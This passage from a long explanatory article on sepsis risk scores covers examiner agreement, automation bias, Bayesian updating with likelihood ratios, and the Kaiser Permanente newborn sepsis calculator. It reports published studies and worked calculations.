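| Solid lung on ultrasound, as in pneumonia | 0.76 to 0.78 |

The 0.30 may be too low because the clinicians judged recordings, which could have picked up the rubbing of skin. Agreement was better for wheezes and fine crackles than for normal breath sounds.

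Training examiners to use the same method can help, but it doesn't always. In one of the knee studies, a reliability coefficient for the bulge sign (a different measure from kappa) rose from 0.82 to 0.97 after the examiners standardised their technique and replaced four grades with yes or no. Examiners in another study also standardised their technique, but their kappa was −0.04, and each examiner's own results were inconsistent when they repeated the kneecap test on the same patients.

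Knee examinations are probably an unfair test of physical examination as a whole. According to AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government agency, examiners agree on most physical findings as closely as two radiologists agree on whether a head scan shows swelling or a mass pressing on the brain. A model that uses the radiologist's report therefore has unreliable inputs too.

A hospital can also use videos to test its own staff. In *Examining Agreement between Clinicians when Assessing Sick Children*, Wagai, Senga and colleagues (2009) showed experts 104 videos covering 11 kinds of sign, then tested Kenyan health workers on 31 of the videos, including 20 on which the experts had clearly agreed. Video lets many people judge the same patient, but only for signs they can see or hear.

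The catheter in Henderson is a reliable sign, since almost anyone who looked below the collarbone would agree it was there. A nurse's sense that a patient "looks grey" is probably much less reliable. It may still be informative, but a second person should examine the patient before anyone makes an expensive or dangerous decision based on it.

### Signs that depend on skin colour

Clinicians judge circulation and infection partly by changes in skin colour, which are harder to see on dark skin. These include mottling, pallor, the redness of an infected leg and the blue tinge of low oxygen (cyanosis). The examiner can instead look at the lips, gums, inner eyelids, palms and nail beds, feel for warmth, swelling or cold knees, and ask the patient or a relative whether the colour has changed.

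Seeing no mottling on dark skin is weaker evidence of good circulation than seeing none on pale skin. A high kappa does not rule out missed mottling, because two examiners who both miss it still agree.

The measurements that go into a score can have the same weakness. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared the oxygen reading from a finger clip with the level in arterial blood. When the clip read 92% to 96%, the arterial level was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of readings from white patients. So a score may be too low for a Black patient whose cyanosis the nurse has also missed, in which case agreement between the score and the nurse is not reassuring.

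### When nobody examines the patient

In *The decline of clinical skills*, a physician describes an elderly woman whom the night team had admitted with a "fever of unknown origin". The physician turned on the light and asked her in Spanish why she had come. She said her right leg hurt, and under the covers it showed visible signs of cellulitis, a skin infection. The resident and student explained that they had examined her in the dark. Any model using their notes would have had a fever but no source of infection as input.

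Verghese, Charlton and colleagues (2015), in *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors*, collected 208 accounts of such errors from physicians. In 63%, nobody had done the relevant examination. In another 14%, the examiner found the relevant sign but misinterpreted it, and in 11%, the examiner missed the sign or did not look for it.

The oversight led to a missed or late diagnosis in 76% of cases, late or absent treatment in 42%, unnecessary treatment in 18% and complications of treatment in 4%. Most often, two physicians had missed the finding. Somebody usually noticed the mistake within five days, but in 66 cases it took longer. Verghese and colleagues estimate that examining the skin, abdomen, groin and genitals more carefully could have prevented half of the oversights.

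These figures describe memorable mistakes and cannot show how often such mistakes happen. The survey went to 5,000 physicians, according to *The Importance of the Physical Exam*, Stanford Health Care's interview with two of the researchers. Those who replied chose which stories to tell, and nobody asked them about examinations that found nothing or led to a pointless series of tests.

### The ENCORE trial

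If skipped examinations cause harm, more thorough ones should prevent it. Douglas, Alexeev and colleagues tested this in the ENCORE trial, which did not involve AI (*Transforming nursing assessment in acute hospitals*, 2024). They randomly assigned general wards at five Australian hospitals to a new system of nursing examination or to usual care, and analysed 29,385 admissions to 10 intervention wards and 19 control wards.

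On the intervention wards, nurses were to examine every patient at the start of every shift by looking, feeling and listening rather than relying on electronic monitors. Each ward decided which checks its specialty needed. The researchers ran workshops, gave every registered nurse a stethoscope and paid for a nurse on each ward to lead the change two days a week. After six months, they began to count outcomes, chiefly calls to the medical emergency team, which comes when a ward patient is deteriorating fast. They expected calls to fall.

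The main result was inconclusive. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate of emergency calls was 31% higher on the intervention wards, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% lower to 77% higher. The unadjusted rate was slightly lower on the intervention wards, at 86.8 calls per 1,000 admissions compared with 90.4, but those wards had younger patients with fewer other illnesses and shorter stays.

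The effects differed sharply between healthier and sicker patients. The rate of emergency calls was 40% lower on the intervention wards among patients with no other illnesses, but higher among those with three or more. For rarer outcomes, the researchers grouped patients by whether they had at most one other illness or at least two. In the healthier group, the odds of unexpected death on the ward were 40% lower with the intervention (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.36 to 0.99). In the sicker group, the odds of an unplanned transfer to intensive care were almost three times as high (2.79, interval 1.42 to 5.47).

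Douglas and colleagues suggest that nurses can often deal with an early problem themselves if the patient is otherwise healthy, and that the right response for a complicated patient is to call for help. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. More examination may also turn up more abnormalities in patients who always have some, and so cause needless calls.

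Deaths among the sicker patients would help decide between these explanations. The odds ratio for unexpected death was 0.94 across all patients and 0.60 in the healthier group, so it was probably close to or above 1 in the sicker group. This doesn't suggest that the extra calls saved lives, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

The researchers planned in advance to compare patients by number of illnesses, which makes the pattern more credible than one found by searching through the data. But 29 wards is a small number for such comparisons, and the researchers advise caution. The result also seems to conflict with the Danish study of NEWS, in which extra data helped most among patients who were already unwell. The two studies measured different things, though. A better prediction does not always lead to a better outcome, and a patient with three chronic illnesses may have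 a low NEWS.

### Writing down an estimate first

Knowing the score can affect even a careful examination. A nurse who has just read that a patient's sepsis score is high will probably search harder for signs of infection and count the doubtful ones. The nurse's opinion then partly repeats the score, and anyone who treats it as separate evidence is double counting. The simplest protection is to do things in a fixed order:

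1. Examine the patient and note the relevant findings, including signs that were absent.
2. Write down a probability for a definite outcome and period, such as "sepsis within 24 hours, 15%".
3. Open the score and check when the system calculated it.
4. If the two differ widely, look for the reason, which may be a blank input or a part of the body that nobody examined.

An examiner's written numerical estimate of risk is harder to adjust in hindsight than an impression. A hospital that keeps these estimates can later test whether its examiners add any information to the score.

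Recording an estimate before looking at the score takes time. If each estimate takes a minute, a ward with 30 patients loses half an hour of nursing time per shift. Delay matters more, because nobody should postpone treating a patient in shock to write down a percentage. Staff often can't examine the patient first anyway. In Henderson, the alert appeared before Hart had examined the patient. A hospital could hide routine scores until somebody enters an estimate, but it can't sensibly hide an alarm. Busy staff may also type any number to get past a compulsory box.

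Estimating the risk before seeing the score therefore suits decisions that can wait a few minutes, such as whether to operate, start a blood thinner or send a patient home. When an alarm prompts the examination, clinicians can realistically still examine the patient before reading the details of the score, but their estimate is no longer independent of it.

### Physicians who saw the score second

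Brennan, Puri and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment*, tried this order with 20 physicians at the University of Florida. MySurgeryRisk is a machine-learning model that predicts complications after surgery from the health record. Each physician read 8 to 10 of 150 summaries of past cases and estimated the risk of six complications. The physicians then saw the model's scores, with the factors that had contributed most, and estimated the risks again.

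| Complication | Physicians' first AUC | Physicians' second AUC | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 48 hours in intensive care | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Over 48 hours on a ventilator | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Cardiovascular complications | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Severe sepsis | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Death within 30 days | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The physicians improved a little on every complication, but only the gain for cardiovascular complications was statistically significant. They changed their estimates very little. For severe sepsis, copying the model would have raised their AUC from 0.54 to 0.78, but they reached only 0.59. When they had overestimated the risk for patients who turned out to be fine, they lowered their estimates by an average of only 5 to 13 points out of 100.

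Clinicians who commit to an estimate before seeing the model's may become too attached to their own. The pilot can't establish this because it had no control group that saw the model's estimate first. It also had no group that reconsidered without the model, so even the small gains may have come from reconsidering alone.

It also provides little evidence about physical examination. The physicians had only a written summary of the data that the model used, so they had no unrecorded information. This was close to the comparison that Meehl studied, in which clinician and formula had the same facts, and the formula again did better. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians might have done better with more data about the patients.

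### Physicians who followed bad advice

Automation bias is the opposite mistake, in which people accept a computer's output even though their own evidence contradicts it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured its effects in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

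Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they were given an ordinary model's advice with an explanation of it. It fell by 11.3 points when the advice came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were images marking what had influenced the model. For the biased model, they showed that it relied on irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, but this did not reverse the loss of accuracy. An explanation like this probably helps only clinicians who already have a view of the case to compare it with.

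Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products should be wrong less often, but users may then trust them more.

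Training in AI does not remove automation bias. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

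One group got advice without errors and scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. The other group got advice with serious errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since the advice in that group's other three cases was sound, the loss on the three cases with errors was probably nearer 28 points.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a remedy and had better results. In it, 72 physicians used advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. An independent second opinion seems to help people notice errors. A physician's own written estimate might help in the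 same way, but this trial did not test that.

All of these experiments used written cases or images. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used a more realistic setting. Intensive care physicians in a simulation suite reviewed the data on six patients with sepsis, examined a mannequin and prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs. They then saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation and could change the prescription. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. However, a mannequin doesn't show physical signs such as mottled knees unless someone adds them.

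### Does the order matter?

The most direct test of the order gives little support for estimating first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomised 70 American physicians to see an AI's analysis of a written case either before or after making their own. The researchers had instructed the AI, a version of GPT-4, to compare the two analyses and criticise both.

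Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI went first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. They also took about a minute less per case, though that difference was not statistically significant.

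Among the physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. So writing down an answer first did not stop them from learning from the AI, but it did not fully protect them from bad advice either. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also reports that physicians occasionally abandoned a correct first diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

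The AI on its own averaged 87%, which probably explains much of Everett and colleagues' result. If an algorithm is usually right and has all the same information as the physician, being swayed by it mostly helps. The case for an independent estimate is stronger when the algorithm may be badly wrong, or when the physician has information it lacks. Physicians often have such information at a real bedside, but in this trial the findings were already in the text. Nobody has yet run the equivalent trial with real patients and a risk score, so the argument for estimating first in that setting rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

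Language models can be swayed too. Everett and colleagues told a model to ignore the physician's input and list diagnoses independently. When physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, all three of their initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes experiments with eight models in which a clinician's reasoning changed the AI's later advice, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. A physician who wants two separate opinions should therefore keep the written estimate out of the prompt until the model has answered.

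### Loss of skill

Estimating first also assumes that clinicians can still make a good estimate unaided. The best-known evidence that AI might erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compares examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after.

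If the AI caused that fall, it is a large effect for three months. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things also changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture.

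The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it. AI usually raises detection, so this suggests something besides lost skill lowered the rates. Even a real effect might be temporary, if doctors used to the highlighting simply looked less carefully on the days without it.

The finding applies only partly to bedside examination. The colonoscopy system performed visual inspection, the skill that the doctors may have lost. A sepsis score based on laboratory results and vital signs doesn't include the appearance of the patient's skin, so it doesn't directly replace a nurse's visual examination. It could still weaken examination indirectly if staff come to think that a low score makes a bedside visit unnecessary. A system that analyzes patients' faces or chest sounds would be a much closer parallel.

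Examination skills were declining long before hospitals adopted algorithmic risk scores. A textbook chapter from McGraw Hill dates the decline to the 1970s and links it to the rise of laboratory tests and imaging. *FAMULATUR PLUS*, a study of a German training course, cites earlier research in which only 37% of physicians detected mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, by listening. In another study, medical students used about 60% of the techniques required for a general examination. If skills fall after a hospital introduces a risk score, the fall could therefore be part of this older trend, so a fair study would need comparison wards without the score.

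The evidence is even thinner for language models. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a 2026 review, treats the erosion of independent reasoning mainly as a concern that commentators and survey respondents have raised. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are already adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and judgment. Regular practice without the score is a sensible safeguard even if the colonoscopy result does not hold up, and examining patients before opening the score provides some of that practice.

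## Calculating a combined risk from a score and a finding

A clinician who has examined a patient and seen their risk score needs to combine the two into a single probability. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes probabilities, does this with one multiplication. It is harder to know whether the numbers being multiplied are the right ones.

### Multiplying the odds

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 10% means odds of 10 to 90, or 1/9. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

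Imagine 1,000 patients who all have a sepsis score of 10% from a well-calibrated model, so that 100 of them have sepsis. A nurse looks for mottled skin and sees it in 50% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio of mottled skin is therefore 5.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Not mottled | 50 | 810 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

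Of the 140 mottled patients, 50 have sepsis, or 36%. Before the examination, the odds were 100/900. Looking only at mottled patients keeps 50% of the top number and 10% of the bottom one, which multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.1, the likelihood ratio. In general:

Odds after the finding = odds from the score × likelihood ratio

Here that is 1/9 × 5 = 5/9, which converts back to 36%.

The absence of a sign is evidence too. Half the patients with sepsis had no mottling, compared with 90% of those without sepsis, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.56. Finding no mottling therefore lowers the risk from 10% to about 6%.

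The multiplication gives the right answer on two conditions. The first is that the score is calibrated, because any error in it carries into the combined risk. If patients with a score of 10% really have a 5% risk, the combined risk is 21% rather than 36%. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a hospital using it would first have to look up how often its own patients with each score had sepsis.

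The finding's likelihood ratio must also be correct for patients who have the same score. The table met this condition because all 1,000 patients had the same score. But published likelihood ratios usually come from patients with different scores, and they are too large if the score already reflects part of the finding.

### The newborn sepsis calculator

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, uses this calculation in the routine care of newborns. Its calculator estimates the risk of early-onset sepsis, a bacterial infection in the first 72 hours of life. Only about one baby in 2,000 has it, but it can kill, and its early signs resemble the ordinary difficulties of adjusting to life after birth. Doctors have therefore given antibiotics to many healthy babies. *Safety and effectiveness of the early-onset sepsis calculator to reduce antibiotic exposure* (van der Weijden, Janssen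 and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% to 15% of newborns receive antibiotics for suspected infection under conventional guidelines.

The calculator starts with a risk score that Puopolo, Draper and colleagues (2011) published in *Estimating the Probability of Neonatal Early-Onset Infection*. The score uses the length of the pregnancy, whether the mother carries group B streptococcus (a common cause of these infections), the time since her waters broke, her highest temperature during labour and any antibiotics she received then.

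The model adds each factor's contribution to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), which is the same as multiplying the odds. In the formula from Kaiser Permanente's *FAQ for EMR Implementation*, each extra degree Fahrenheit in the mother's temperature adds 0.868 to the log-odds, which multiplies the baby's odds of infection by 2.4. Group B streptococcus in the mother multiplies the odds by 1.8, and broad-spectrum antibiotics given at least four hours before birth multiply them by 0.31.

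Users also calibrate the score by choosing the local rate of infection. Changing it from 0.3 to 0.6 per 1,000 doubles every baby's estimated odds of infection. This choice can change treatment. *Antibiotic Management for Early-Onset Sepsis in Neonates* describes a comparison in which seven babies had positive blood cultures. Raising the assumed rate from 0.5 to 0.8 per 1,000 moved two of them from testing to antibiotics.

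Next comes the examination, which puts the baby into one of three categories:

- Clinically ill: the baby has a continuing need for breathing support, needs oxygen for more than two hours or needs drugs to maintain blood pressure. A seizure or a very low Apgar score (a quick rating of a newborn's condition) at five minutes also counts.
- Equivocal: one abnormality lasts more than four hours, or two or more last over two hours. The abnormalities are a heart rate above 160, a breathing rate above 60, a temperature above 38.0°C or below 36.4°C, and laboured breathing that does not require oxygen.
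- Well-appearing: the baby has no persistent abnormality.

The likelihood ratios come from *Stratification of Risk of Early-Onset Sepsis in Newborns ≥34 Weeks' Gestation* (Escobar, Puopolo and colleagues, 2014), which compared 350 infected babies with 1,063 uninfected ones, drawn from 608,014 births at 14 hospitals. Clinical illness occurred in 42% of infected babies and 2.9% of all babies, a ratio of 14.5.

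The calculator's original multipliers were higher than these estimates because Kaiser Permanente used the upper end of each 95% confidence interval, to err towards treatment. The last two columns apply the multipliers to a baby whose risk at birth is 0.5 per 1,000 and use the action thresholds listed in MSD Manuals' *Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis Risk Prediction*.

| Examination | Best estimate (95% interval) | Multiplier used | Risk per 1,000 | Advice |
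|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-appearing | 0.36 (0.31–0.41) | 0.41 | 0.2 | Routine care |
| Equivocal | 3.75 (2.83–5.00) | 5.0 | 2.5 | Blood culture, vital signs every 4 hours |
| Clinically ill | 14.5 (10.2–21.2) | 21.2 | 10.5 | Antibiotics |

For the equivocal baby, the updated odds are 0.0005/0.9995 × 5 = 0.0025. When a disease is this rare, odds and probability are almost equal, so multiplying the risk itself by 5 gives nearly the same answer. This shortcut fails at the higher risks common in adult sepsis, where multiplying a 30% risk by 5 would give 150%.

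The cautious multipliers would not change the advice for this baby, but they do for others. For a baby with equivocal findings and a risk at birth of 0.7 per 1,000, the multiplier of 5 gives a risk of 3.5 per 1,000, which is above the threshold of 3 for antibiotics. The best estimate of the multiplier, 3.75, gives a risk of 2.6, and the advice is a blood culture.

If a baby's condition changes in the first 24 hours, staff replace the old category with the new one. If a baby was well at four hours and becomes equivocal at sixteen, the risk rises from 0.2 to 2.5 per 1,000. Multiplying 0.2 by 5 would give 1, which is too low, because the equivocal category already allows for babies who looked well at first.

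### Does the calculator meet the two conditions?

The data give some support to the assumption that the examination adds to the evidence from the mother's risk factors. Among babies with a risk at birth below 0.65 per 1,000, Escobar and colleagues report infection rates of 0.11 per 1,000 for those who appeared well and 1.31 per 1,000 for those with equivocal findings. The rates differ twelvefold, while the best estimates of the likelihood ratios predict a difference of about tenfold, so the examination was at least as informative in low-risk babies as in babies overall. The estimates for babies at higher risk are too imprecise for a useful check.

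The calculator's calibration is more doubtful. In *Brief comments on three existing approaches for managing neonates at risk*, Vaccina, Luglio and colleagues (2021) relay a technical criticism that its absolute risks may be inaccurate. They add that 32% of the babies with positive cultures in the original data had no symptoms. If some of those babies were not really ill, the model overestimates the risk.

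Hospital practice can also distort an input. Kaiser Permanente's *General FAQ* warns that routinely giving mothers fever-reducing drugs will make the calculated risk too low, because the hospitals that supplied the original data rarely did so. It also acknowledges that the accuracy of the examination categories is hard to estimate between 12 and 24 hours after birth. The original study classified babies by their first 12 hours, and Kaiser Permanente extended the period as a precaution.

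### Antibiotics and missed infections

The calculator clearly reduces antibiotic use compared with older guidelines. Vaccina and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 13 before-and-after studies with 175,752 infants, in which antibiotic use fell by 44%. With the calculator, 28% of infected babies started antibiotics more than 24 hours after birth, compared with 29% without it. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.26 to 3.52, so a large increase in late treatment is still possible.

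Van der Weijden and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 10 Dutch hospitals with 1,830 newborns who had at least one risk factor. Five hospitals used the calculator, and the others used a checklist that recommended antibiotics for one major warning sign or two lesser ones. Doctors started antibiotics within 24 hours for 7.2% of babies in the calculator group and 26.6% in the checklist group. Treated babies in the calculator group stayed on antibiotics longer (a median of 5.5 days against 2.1), but the group's total number of treatment days was much lower.

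Signs of harm, mostly a need for breathing support, occurred in 7.0% of babies in the calculator group and 14.6% in the checklist group. This difference is suspiciously large, since the calculator doesn't treat breathing problems. The calculator hospitals had fewer babies with respiratory distress from the start, 12.9% compared with 27.7%. Adjusting for that imbalance changed the relative risk of harm from 0.48 to 0.74. The imbalance probably also exaggerates the fall in antibiotic use, because laboured breathing is a reason to give antibiotics under either system.

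The trial had only five proven infections, two of them in the calculator group, and all five babies received antibiotics soon after birth. Five infections are far too few to show how often the calculator misses one.

*Stratification of Culture-Proven Early-Onset Sepsis Cases* (Achten, Plötz and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on missed infections. It is a pooled analysis that applied the calculator to 234 babies with proven infections, from 18 studies covering more than 459,000 births.

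| Calculator's advice | First assessment | By 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Give or strongly consider antibiotics | 40.6% | 61.1% |
| Check vital signs frequently | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Routine care | 44.0% | 27.8% |

The arithmetic explains most of the calculator's misses. A well-appearing baby reaches the antibiotic threshold only if the risk at birth is above about 7 per 1,000, roughly 15 times the average. Most infected babies start well below that, so the calculator can flag them only once they look ill.

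Some infected babies have no symptoms on the first day, so an examination then can miss them. Escobar and colleagues reviewed 55 infected babies whom their method had placed in its lowest-risk group. Thirty never had symptoms in hospital, and 22 had none until after 24 hours. The other three collapsed suddenly or had signs that the categories leave out, such as a persistent blue colour or poor circulation.

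*Categorical Risk Stratification for Neonatal Early Onset Sepsis using Suspected Intraamniotic Infection* (Rick, Copp and colleagues, 2023) compared the calculator with a simpler rule, which called for a blood culture if the mother probably had an infection in the womb or if the baby's examination was abnormal. The rule identified 90% of 52 infected babies, compared with 67% for the calculator, but it also flagged 16% of uninfected babies, twice as many as the calculator. Of the 12 infected babies whom only the rule identified, 11 looked well and had mothers with a fever, usually a mild one.

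That comparison probably favours the rule. The hospital had been testing every baby whose mother was diagnosed with chorioamnionitis, an infection of the membranes around the baby that doctors recognise largely by fever. An infected baby who looked well was therefore more likely to be found if the mother had a fever, which the rule also relies on. For seven of the 12, the calculator recommended checking vital signs every four hours. When Rick and colleagues counted that advice as a positive result, the calculator's sensitivity rose to 87%.

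### Observation without a score

Some paediatricians would drop the calculation for babies who look well and examine them repeatedly instead. In the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, staff examine babies with risk factors at 1, 3, 6, 12, 18, 24, 36 and 48 hours, noting general condition, skin colour and breathing. Major signs lead to an immediate blood culture and antibiotics. For minor signs, a doctor may wait and re-examine the baby every two hours.

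The main argument for serial observation is that fewer babies are given antibiotics. *Should we give antibiotics to neonates with mild non-progressive symptoms* (Berardi, Zinani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 3,445 births at a hospital in Modena that used serial observation. Doctors there gave antibiotics to 1.9% of the babies. If they had followed the calculator, they would have treated 5.4%, including 126 babies who stayed well without treatment.

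But most of that gap came from an exception to the calculation, and Bayes' rule accounts for little of it. The calculator firmly recommended antibiotics for only 55 babies, or 1.6%. For another 131, the recommendation was to "strongly consider" them, a safeguard the developers added for babies who look ill even though their calculated risk is below 3 per 1,000.

No baby in the Modena study had a proven infection, so the study can't show whether waiting is safe. At the region's usual rate, that many births would include only about one case on average. In *Real-world use of Serial Clinical Observation in culture-proven early-onset sepsis*, Miselli, Lugli and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing evidence in seven years of births across the whole region, analysing 57 babies infected with group B streptococcus or *E. coli*.

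Of these babies, 24 were ill at birth, and following the calculator's advice at four hours would have meant antibiotics for 21 of them. Another 26 looked well at birth and fell ill later. Sixteen of those had no known risk factors, so they were not on the observation schedule. The calculator would have done no better for this group, since its advice at four hours would have been routine care for 19 of the 26. The median time from their first signs of illness to antibiotics was six hours.

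The two approaches therefore seem to miss many of the same babies, those who look well and whose mothers have few or no risk factors. Advocates of observation don't regard this as a failure. The review *Neonatal Sepsis* says that when a baby who at first looked well becomes ill under observation, this is an expected outcome, not a missed case. That is reasonable, but the same definition should apply to the calculator, because its users are also supposed to keep watching the baby and recalculate the risk.

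A more useful difference is that the Italian scheme treats grey, pale or marbled skin as a major sign, which the calculator does not include. In Miselli and colleagues' study, five of the 15 babies with severe disease had grey, pale or mottled skin when they fell ill. Because the calculator can class a grey baby with normal vital signs as "well-appearing", a nurse using it should not take that term literally.

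No randomised trial has compared the calculator with serial observation. The calculator has better evidence from comparisons with older checklists. Serial observation seems to lead to less treatment, but it requires staff who can examine babies on time, day and night.

### How high a risk justifies treatment

A combined risk is useful for a decision only when there is something to compare it with. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed in 1975 how to derive a treatment threshold from the consequences of treating. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating one who does not. If the probability of disease is p, treating produces an average gain of:

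p × B − (1 − p) × H

Treatment is worthwhile when this is above zero. The break-even point is where p × B equals (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

Treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

If the benefit to a patient with sepsis is three times the harm to a patient without it, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. In odds, the threshold is harm divided by benefit (H/B), here 1/3. A doctor who has multiplied the odds can compare the result directly with 1/3.

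The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of benefit to harm that a treatment threshold implies. The newborn calculator's threshold of 3 per 1,000 makes sense if the benefit of early antibiotics to an infected baby is about 332 times the harm to an uninfected one. Parents might disagree with that figure, and Escobar and colleagues suggested involving parents in deciding how many babies to treat to avoid missing one case.

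This gives a way to judge the calculator's latest revision, which re-estimated the model on 412,595 births from a more recent period and replaced the cautious multipliers with best estimates. *Update to the Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis Calculator Utilizing a Contemporary Cohort* (2024) reports that sensitivity rose from 76% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the new version, doctors would treat 158 more babies for each extra infection identified. If one early treatment is worth 332 unnecessary ones, the revision is worthwhile, provided the gain in sensitivity is real.

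B and H depend on the patient as well as the disease. In Henderson, the dialysis catheter raised H, which raised the threshold for giving fluids.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying a baby's risk again because the obstetrician has diagnosed chorioamnionitis would count much of the effect of the mother's fever twice. The diagnosis correlates with her temperature and the time since her waters broke, which are both already in the score. The calculator's developers deliberately left the diagnosis out for this reason, and because doctors apply it inconsistently.

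In the adult example, mottled skin with a likelihood ratio of 5 appeared to raise a 10% risk to 36%. Suppose the score already reflects half of that evidence, perhaps because doctors order a lactate test when they see mottled skin and the model uses the result. Evidence adds on the log scale, so the remaining half corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.24, the square root of 5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 2.24 gives odds of 0.25, which is a probability of 20% rather than 36%.

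| How much of the finding is already in the score | Correct multiplier | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 36% |
| Half | 2.24 | 20% |
| All | 1 | 10% |

If the treatment threshold is 25%, the doctor who ignores the overlap between the score and the finding treats the patient, and the doctor who allows for it does not, even though both did the examination and the multiplication correctly.

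A sign can be five times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without, yet have a multiplier of only 2.24 once the score is known, because patients with the same score resemble one another. Patients without sepsis who score 10% are often sicker than the average patient without sepsis, so they are more likely to have mottled skin. Patients with sepsis who score only 10% often have milder cases than most, so they are less likely to have it. Among 1,000 patients with a score of 10%, a nurse might see mottling in 38 of the 100 with sepsis (38%) and 153 of the 900 without (17%), a ratio of 2.24.

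### Measuring the overlap

Nobody can tell by introspection that a score contains half of a finding. A hospital can estimate it, though, with logistic regression, a standard method for fitting probabilities to past data. The outcome is whether each patient had sepsis, and the two predictors are the score's log-odds and the finding:

Log-odds of sepsis = a + b × (log-odds from the score) + c × (1 if the finding is present, 0 if absent)

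The regression finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the earlier patients. If the pattern in those 1,000 patients held at every level of the score, the result would be roughly a = −0.29, b = 1 and c = 1.10.

The coefficient c measures what the finding adds once the score is known. It would be zero if the score already contained all the information in the finding. Here c is 1.10, and e^1.10 is 3.0, so a mottled patient has three times the odds of sepsis of an unmottled patient with the same score. This ratio is larger than the likelihood ratio of 2.24 because it compares patients who have the sign with patients who don't, while the likelihood ratio compares the odds after seeing the sign with the odds before anyone looked.

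The coefficient b shows how much weight to give differences between scores. It is below 1 if the model exaggerates those differences, scoring high-risk patients too high and low-risk patients too low. It can also fall because the finding carries some of the same information as the score.

The constant *a* shifts everyone's risk up or down. Part of that shift can correct a score that is too high or too low overall. In this example, the score is accurate, and *a* is negative only because normal skin slightly lowers the risk.

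For a patient with a score of 10%, the log-odds are −2.20. Without mottling, the equation gives −2.20 − 0.29 = −2.49, or a risk of 7.7%. With mottling, it gives −1.39, or a risk of 20%. The uncorrected likelihood ratios gave 6% without mottling and 36% with it, so double counting also understates the risk after a normal examination.

The data for this are harder to get than the software. For each past patient, the hospital needs three things:

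- the score as it stood at the time of the examination, rather than the highest score of the stay
- a record of whether the finding was present or absent, made before the examiner knew the outcome and preferably before seeing the score
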